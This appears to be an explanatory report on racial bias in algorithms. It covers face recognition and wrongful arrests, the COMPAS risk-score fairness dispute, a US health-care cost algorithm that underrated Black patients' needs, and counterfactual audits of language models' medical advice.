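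The sheriff's office that runs FACES told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that its results "are never 'matches'" and that an officer who makes an arrest because of one is solely liable. Its training materials do require an independent investigation. But an organisation that supplies 196 agencies can foresee that some officers will ignore this requirement, and it could refuse to search with very poor pictures.

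### What Gender Shades and NIST measured

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made racial differences in the error rates of face software widely known. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by skin tone. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled each face male or female. IBM's product mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

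*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, although campaigners often cite these figures as error rates for face recognition. None of the products compared a face with a gallery or identified anyone, so the study could not show how often a police search would return the wrong person. It did show that companies were selling software that worked much worse for darker-skinned women, which gave regulators good reason to test other face software.

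The following year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face identification algorithms on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that, when comparing two pictures at a time, many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The gap between Asian and white faces was often small for algorithms developed in Asia, which suggests that training data caused much of the problem.

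African American women had the highest false positive rates in searches of a gallery, the method police use to look for suspects. But a few algorithms had no detectable gap between groups in these searches, and they were among the most accurate. An average over 189 algorithms is therefore a poor guide to the one a particular police force has bought.

NIST now runs the test continuously and publishes new results as companies submit algorithms. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, used those results in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* to argue that the gap has nearly closed. It reported that the 20 best algorithms were between 99.7% and 99.8% accurate for Black men, white men, Black women and white women.

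This kind of accuracy measures how often software recognises two pictures of the same person. A missed match is a false negative, which lets a culprit go unnoticed. Police arrested Williams because of a false positive, in which software matches pictures of two different people. An algorithm can recognise people from every group equally well and still mistake different people for each other more often in one group. A 2024 report by the US National Academies concluded that even the best algorithms designed in Western countries still had relatively higher false positive rates for Black people and some other groups, though the rates were low in absolute terms.

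### The Home Office's tests of UK police systems

British police search a national database of custody photographs to identify suspects. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had run on the database's software. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software still returned a candidate. The rates below are for a low threshold.

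| People searched for | Searches that returned a wrong candidate | Per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The software returned an innocent candidate about 140 times as often for Black people as for white people, and about 250 times as often for Black women.

The police already knew about the disparity. According to The Guardian, police chiefs raised the match threshold in 2024 to reduce it, but reversed the decision after the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably useful leads, so the police had a reason to reverse the decision, but they knowingly returned to a setting under which most of the false matches were of Black and Asian people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that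 showed no statistically significant bias in testing.

The laboratory had earlier tested the live system that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the forces used, but Black people set off more false alerts at lower settings. The result supports the claim that good software at a strict threshold can treat groups much more equally. However, the strict setting produced very few false alerts, so the test could have missed a modest gap.

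### How much a better algorithm would help

If better software cut the false match rate from one in a million to one in a billion for every group, searches of ten million photographs would produce a false match only about once in every 100 searches. Even a tenfold difference between groups would matter much less. But if the police also searched a gallery 100 times as large, each search would still produce one false match on average.

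Most benchmark results come from much clearer photographs than detectives have. In a 2020 analysis of NIST's data, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, noted that one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% with high-quality mugshots to 9.3% with pictures taken in ordinary surroundings. Those errors are missed matches, but poor light and an averted face also remove details that distinguish one person from another. Cameras often expose dark skin badly in low light, so picture quality can itself create a racial gap in accuracy.

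Police also do not always use the best algorithm. Florida's system runs software from the French company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. In a NIST test that WIRED reported in 2019, Idemia's algorithms falsely matched Black women about once in 1,000 comparisons at a setting that falsely matched white women once in 10,000. Later versions may have narrowed this gap, but a police force benefits only if it installs them. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the first county's police did not know who had run the search.

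Where organisations use the software also affects who is harmed. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. The Federation of American Scientists reports that bad matches led staff to confront customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and that staff searched an 11-year-old girl. Even if error rates are the same for every group, a company that scans mostly Black customers will wrongly accuse more Black people. If it scans 9,000 Black customers and 1,000 white customers and wrongly flags 1% of each group, it will accuse 90 innocent Black people and ten innocent white people.

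Greater accuracy may make officers less careful. A better algorithm returns more convincing lookalikes, and officers who have often seen it succeed will trust the next result more. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man, in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Biometric Update reports that the suspect was an Amazon delivery driver and that police did not ask Amazon about him. A police spokesman disputed that the department has made false arrests based on face recognition matches.

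Written rules help only if they specify what officers should do. Police policies in Florence and Jacksonville Beach both treated a match as only a lead. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) includes a similar warning that face recognition alone does not establish probable cause, the standard for an arrest. But according to the ACLU's complaint, the Jacksonville Beach policy did not specify what further evidence an officer needed, how to judge a picture's quality or what to tell a judge. Fargo allegedly had no policy on face recognition when its police sought Lipps's arrest.

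Indiana has adopted a rule like Detroit's, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Such rules should also cover an officer's own comparison of two photographs, which was the only confirmation police had before arresting Kimberlee Williams. Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict police use of face recognition in other ways. At least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned it, which prevents these arrests but also loses the correct leads the technology produces. Police could keep those leads if they were required to have evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or proof that the person was in the right state. This requirement would have cleared Dillon, Lipps and Osorio before their arrests.

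## COMPAS and the dispute over what counts as a fair score

In many American courts, judges receive a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. They can consider it when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial or, after a conviction, whether to impose prison or probation. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is one of the most widely used programs for producing these scores. In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, its developer, denied this. The two sides' main figures are compatible because they used different definitions of fairness.

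### What COMPAS asks and how judges use it

COMPAS dates from the 1990s and builds on an older risk questionnaire, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. It uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported that they cover whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends use illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal". None is about race, but several answers could act as proxies for it. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, said that leaving out items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would make the score less accurate.

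Most of the 137 answers do not affect the risk score. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority concern a person's needs, such as treatment or housing. The company keeps the formula secret, but according to its user guide, the risk scores are based largely on criminal history. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1–4 labelled low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

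Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS scores in 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial, because its jail was overcrowded. Judge John Hurley, who oversaw most of those hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. He had raised bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each for two teenage girls who took a child's bicycle and scooter, and they spent two nights in jail. One had never been arrested before and had a medium score. Hurley could not recall whether the girls' scores had influenced his decision.

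In Wisconsin, judges also saw the scores at sentencing. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's high score for violence, rejected the deal and sent him to state prison for two years. Brennan later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

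### ProPublica's analysis of Broward County

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It compared errors using 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor local offences. It treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending.

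| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who had a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. The score for violent crime showed a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It also predicted poorly, since only 20% of the people it marked as medium or high risk were later arrested for a violent crime.

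### The defence of the score

Northpointe replied that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both races, as the last row of the table shows. Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, made a related argument from the same records in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants were arrested again, compared with 56% and 53% for medium scores and 75% and 73% for high scores. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 70% for Black and 69% for white defendants.

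By this standard, COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race. Where the rates differed, Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants in the same category, so the scores did not overstate Black defendants' risk of rearrest relative to white defendants.

The same COMPAS score indicated a higher risk of rearrest for men than for women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high-risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge who treated a high score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of rearrest.

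### How the false positive rate depends on the base rate

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why equally reliable scores can produce such unequal errors. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
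- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

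Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 300 of them. Since 60% of flags are correct, the score also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the group with a base rate of 0.4, the score correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 27%.

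If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exception is a score that never flags anyone wrongly. Chouldechova checked Broward's data at every possible cut-off and found that the error rates were always unequal.

The equation allows a smaller gap than Broward's. Part of that gap arose because COMPAS missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. If it had missed 28% of white reoffenders, as it did of Black ones, with the same PPV as before, the white false positive rate would have been about 32% instead of 23.5%. A more accurate score would also narrow the gap. With PPV at 0.8 and FNR at 0.2, the false positive rates in the example fall from 40% and 27% to 20% and 13%.

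### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

A separate theorem covers scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off between high and low risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions for such a score. It must be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not. They proved that no score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

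A short calculation shows why. Let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of people who do not. The average score of the whole group is then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. In a calibrated score this average must equal the base rate *p*, which gives:

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If *y* is 0.6, *x* must be 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 0.4. The two groups can have the same *x* and *y* only if prediction is perfect, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0.

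When base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions, but it is useless for telling people apart. More informative scores may also meet them, but are not guaranteed to. Requiring only approximate fairness helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

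### Criticisms of ProPublica's method

Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had designed the scores for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This difference does limit what the results show about other uses. But Broward gave the scores to judges at bail hearings, so errors could affect defendants there.

They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores. When they flagged only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black and 5% for white defendants. The gap in percentage points shrank, but the ratio between the groups grew from about 1.9 to nearly 3. ProPublica had done the same check and found a similar result.

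Flores and colleagues' objections to ProPublica's regressions are stronger. One regression found Black defendants 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. The researchers pointed out that a higher average score is not evidence of bias if the group also has more new arrests. They also criticised ProPublica for using a result with a *p*-value of 0.0578 to conclude that the score worked differently by race. That value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, which is already lenient for a sample of more than 10,000 people.

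Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. These factors explained some of the gap in false positives, but not all.

The data also had weaknesses. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 3.75% had a wrong match between a score and a criminal record. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) re-examined how the journalists had built the dataset, which many other researchers have since used. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 was followed for less than two years. An analyst who keeps such people only if they had a new arrest will overstate the base rate and PPV. The false positive rate would not change,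 because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest.

Northpointe complained that ProPublica had understated the score's accuracy by including people with short follow-up in one analysis. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that this analysis used a Cox regression, which accounts for how long each person was followed.

Some later accounts claim more than ProPublica measured. *Algorithmic fairness* infers from ProPublica's error rates that more white than Black reoffenders received lighter sentences or parole. ProPublica compared scores with arrests and did not examine sentences or parole decisions in Broward, which does not use COMPAS for sentencing. It found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial, and noted that people with high scores may simply have been too poor to pay for their release.

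### Rearrest as a label

Both sides used arrests to measure reoffending, although judges want to know who will commit crimes, and police never solve many crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people whom ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without getting caught. Some of those counted as reoffenders may also have been innocent of the offence for which police arrested them.

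If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another, a score can be calibrated for arrests but not for crimes. Suppose police catch 70% of reoffenders in group A and 50% in group B, and a given score means a 35% chance of rearrest in both. That score corresponds to a 50% chance of reoffending in group A (0.35/0.7), but a 70% chance in group B (0.35/0.5). A judge who treats the score as the risk of crime will be too harsh on group A compared with group B, and testing the score against arrest records won't reveal the mistake.

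The base rates in Broward could partly reflect policing in this way. If equal shares of Black and white defendants had reoffended, police would have had to catch the Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often to produce rearrest rates of 51.4% and 39.4%. That is plausible for drug possession and minor driving offences, which police mostly discover by stopping people. Policing is a weaker explanation for violent crime, which police more often hear about from victims and witnesses. Yet Flores and colleagues found a larger relative gap in new arrests for violence, at 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants. Arrest records alone can't show how much of either gap comes from policing.

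The theorems do not resolve this problem, because they take the recorded outcome as given. They prove that a score cannot satisfy every definition of fairness when the recorded base rates differ, but not that those rates are accurate or that a court ought to act on them.

### Choosing which errors matter

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". As with the clinic that flagged patients, the choice depends partly on what a court does with the score. If a high score leads to jail, false positives cause the harm, and Black defendants in Broward would suffer more of it. If a high score leads to drug treatment or help with housing, white defendants would miss out on that help more often.

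A court also has to weigh the two errors against each other. If releasing someone who reoffends is *r* times as bad as jailing someone who would not have, it makes sense to jail anyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio that range from 2.6 to more than 15. The threshold for jail would be a risk of 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15. But even the people whom COMPAS rated low-risk had rearrest rates of 29% and 35%, so a court that applied these thresholds to the risk of any new arrest, including one for a trivial offence, would jail nearly everyone. A court therefore has to decide which future crimes are serious enough to justify detention before deciding how many errors to accept.

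A county could bring the false positive rates closer together by using a separate cut-off for each race. In Flores and colleagues' figures, the false positive rate is 22% for white defendants when medium and high scores are flagged, and 14% for Black defendants when only high scores are flagged. A cut-off for Black defendants between the start of the medium range and the start of the high range would make the rates about equal. But a white defendant with a score of 5 could then go to jail while a Black defendant with the same score went home, although medium scores meant almost the same chance of rearrest for both. Openly treating people differently by race would also be hard to defend in an American court.

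Equalising errors can also affect public safety. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used Broward's data to show that the trade-off between safety and common fairness rules can be large in practice. A county still has to decide which to prefer. Someone who believes that jailing people for predicted crimes is rarely justified will accept a greater loss of safety than someone who lives near the likely victims.

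### COMPAS against lay people

The argument for tolerating unequal errors is stronger if COMPAS predicts much better than people do. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested this with 400 online participants, most of whom had little or no expertise in criminal justice. Each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether the person would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later study of the same question, gives their accuracy as 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

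Neither figure is impressive, because predicting that nobody in ProPublica's sample would be arrested again would have been right 55% of the time. The company equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had not tested their work on an independent sample. It was right about the inputs, but that does not change how many defendants the participants classified correctly.

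The experiment does not show that judges do as well as COMPAS. Judges see much more than a short description, and they may give too much weight to a defendant's manner or a shocking detail. Flores and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical tools predicted reoffending better than unaided professional judgement. They argue that returning to subjective judgement would be unethical, and that tools based on objective data can help reduce existing racial bias in the justice system.

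### Courts and researchers since 2016

The leading court ruling on COMPAS, in the case of Eric Loomis, came less than two months after ProPublica's report. Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from police and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS scales, and the judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula, that the score described groups instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

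The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote for the court that Loomis could check the report's 21 answers about his criminal history, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer this way, but not found out how much each answer counted. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it took sex into account.

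The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports containing COMPAS scores must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The reports must also state that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

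These limits are hard to enforce. The court accepted the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence on Loomis without the score, but a judge may not know how much a number influenced him. The warning about race is also hard to apply, because it does not specify whether a judge should lower a Black defendant's score or by how much. If the judge did lower it, a given score would no longer mean the same chance of rearrest for both races.

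Reliance on risk scores has continued to grow. By 2016, Bradley noted, Kentucky law required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, and Washington law required them to do so whenever a risk assessment report was available. Idaho required many presentence reports to include reoffending rates for people at low, moderate and high risk.

Castillo (2026) summarised a study, which he co-wrote, of a problem that comparisons between groups can miss. Models that predicted reoffending by prison inmates with similar accuracy gave the same inmate different ratings, so an inmate's treatment could depend on which model an agency bought. The researchers propose using the lower risk rating when models disagree. This would reduce false positives but miss more people who reoffend, and it would narrow the racial gap only if the models disagreed more often about Black inmates who would not reoffend.

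Michigan planned to begin testing a tool that predicts prisoners' behavior in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026, according to *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026). The nonprofit Recidiviz helped develop the system, which uses continually updated data to help set a prisoner's security level. That level affects how freely prisoners can move and which courses they can take. Officials expect predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate, but their announcement did not explain how they calculated this. If the system learns from misconduct reports, it could repeat the problem with rearrest, because guards record more misconduct by the prisoners they watch most closely.

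## The US health-care algorithm that used cost to stand for illness

Nobody could compare COMPAS scores with the crimes people had committed, because the available records showed only arrests. Hospitals keep separate records of illness, such as diagnoses and laboratory results, so researchers could check whether a widely used health-care score measured what its users thought it measured. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need.

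### A programme for the sickest patients

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex health problems. These patients get a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients most likely to benefit. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

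Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the largest of these tools at a big academic hospital. The tool calculated a score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th. The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white.

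### How accurate predictions disadvantaged Black patients

The disadvantage arose in three steps:

1. The health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients.
2. The developer trained the model to predict the next year's total cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.
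3. The hospital used predicted cost to decide who needed help. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score.

Suppose Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Carol sees several specialists, and her care costs $21,000 a year. Denise can't get time off work for those appointments, so her care costs $18,000. The model predicts both figures exactly. If the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $20,000, it will accept Carol but not Denise. Denise's predicted cost would match Carol's only if she developed another illness that cost $3,000 a year to treat, which would make her sicker than Carol.

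In the hospital's records, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of diagnoses could understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the gap in blood sugar alone would mean a 30% difference in the risk of death.

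Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores, which was true only when comparing patients who were equally ill. Overall, Black patients had a slightly higher average score than white patients (52nd percentile versus 50th) and their care cost 12% more, but they had 58% more active chronic illnesses. Someone who compared only the average scores might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients.

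The study did not determine why the health system spent less on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, work and child care can make appointments harder for even insured patients to attend. Doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust may also contribute. In one trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

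Removing race from the inputs could not solve this problem because the developer had already done so. Removing race can help when a formula uses it explicitly. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should no longer consider race when interpreting lung-function tests, after concerns that lung disease in Black patients was going undiagnosed.

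### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a fairer selection. They compared white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until patients at the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model would probably not achieve such a large change, because it would have to predict illnesses that the simulation already knew patients had developed.

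They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, each with a different label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table covers the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of selected patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
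| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The programme is also partly meant to save money, which care management does mostly by preventing emergencies. The illness model was worse at finding the most expensive patients, but it found almost as large a share of avoidable costs as the total-cost model did, so the hospital would have given up little of its potential savings.

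Doctors did not correct much of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The difference was not statistically significant.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the developer then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

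*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the original findings as limited to one algorithm at one medical centre. The developer's replication largely resolves the concern about relying on a single centre. The evidence for the fix is less complete, because the 84% figure comes from one measure of bias and the study reports a plan to release an improved product but no results from hospitals that used it.

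### Why most outside audits would have missed it

Developers usually keep commercial algorithms secret, so outside researchers often have only the scores, or must enter invented cases and compare the results. Neither approach would have revealed this problem. The average scores looked slightly favourable to Black patients, and the algorithm did not use race as an input, so invented patients who differed only in race would have received identical scores.

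Testing the scores against actual costs would also have shown almost no disparity, since the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both races. This was the industry's normal test, and the Society of Actuaries had used it to judge the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. Obermeyer and colleagues had to link each patient's score to medical records to find the disparity, and they also needed the algorithm's inputs and label to explain it.

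Spending can distort a model through its inputs as well. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted strokes. These identify people who use a lot of health care, but they do not cause strokes. A model that relies on them may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor, and an auditor who can't see the inputs would struggle to find out why.

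### US rules on clinical algorithms

The cost algorithm had a disparate impact, but the study found no evidence that its developer intended one. That distinction now matters more in American law. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and regulations under it had long covered practices with discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. In April 2025, an executive order called for an end to disparate-impact liability wherever possible, on the grounds that it conflicted with the Constitution and civil rights law. The Justice Department changed its own Title VI regulations that December, citing the order as support in the Federal Register (2025).

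The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed on 23 July 2026, announcing the end of disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations (HHS, 2026). The change took effect immediately and without public consultation, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* had opposed the earlier Justice Department change on the grounds that such protections let people challenge barriers that "may appear neutral on paper" but cause real harm, a description that fits the cost algorithm well.

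A separate 2024 rule applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes, to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. Organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply, which included making reasonable efforts to identify where they used such tools. The American College of Radiology warned that HHS's enforcement plans had become less clear after the department removed online guidance and reorganised its staff.

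That rule is still partly in force. A federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity, but the Federal Register's list of void provisions (2026) does not include the one on decision tools. Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) described the remaining provisions as in force on 16 July, a week before HHS changed its Title VI regulations. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so hospitals may now argue that the rule on tools covers only intentional discrimination. If courts agree, regulators would find it hard to act against a score like this one unless a hospital kept using it despite knowing about the disparity.

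### Changing only the patient's race

Several recent experiments tested whether language models' medical advice on a written case changes with the patient's race. Researchers keep the medical details the same and change only the stated race or the name. Such a test can't reveal a poor choice of what to predict, so the cost algorithm would have passed it.

Pain is an obvious subject because doctors have no objective measure of it, and American studies have repeatedly found that Black patients are undertreated. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations. They used six cases of their own and, for most of the models, 50 written by a clinician. Each case had versions in which the patient was a Black, white, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and they compared the other versions with the one about a white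 man.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after Young and Matthews corrected for the number of tests. In the clinician's 50 cases, no average pain rating differed by more than 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. A less strict correction, applied separately within each configuration, left six significant differences, all in favour of Black patients. One DeepSeek configuration, for example, offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

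The results for opioids were less precise, and in some configurations the data could not rule out racial gaps of more than 10 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more. Depending on the configuration, between 6% and 93% of responses gave the white man the high dose. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models were small or older, so the findings may not apply to those companies' best models in late 2026.

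In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the urgency of 352 real visits to children's emergency departments. They then added one line of background, such as the patient's race, and told the models to ignore it unless it changed the medical urgency. A "Non-Hispanic Black" label changed 19.0% of the answers from a model called Qwen2.5-7B. That figure alone is weak evidence of racial bias, because a "White" label changed 15.9%, or 11 fewer cases, and a note that the patient had arrived on a weekday during the day changed 19.9%.

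Much of the effect therefore seems to come from adding any text at all. The Black label lowered the urgency rating in 10.5% of cases and the white label in 8.8%, a difference of six cases. After Aljohani and colleagues trained the model further on triage cases, the Black label changed 4.3% of its answers and the white label 4.8%. They also cite a larger experiment by Omar and colleagues, which tested nine models on 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases and found that the advice differed by race, income and housing without medical justification.

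Two experiments in medical imaging found small differences or none. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences in diagnostic accuracy when it worked from text, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few significant differences among male patients. Across the three models, four of 108 comparisons were significant, compared with about five expected by chance at the usual threshold.

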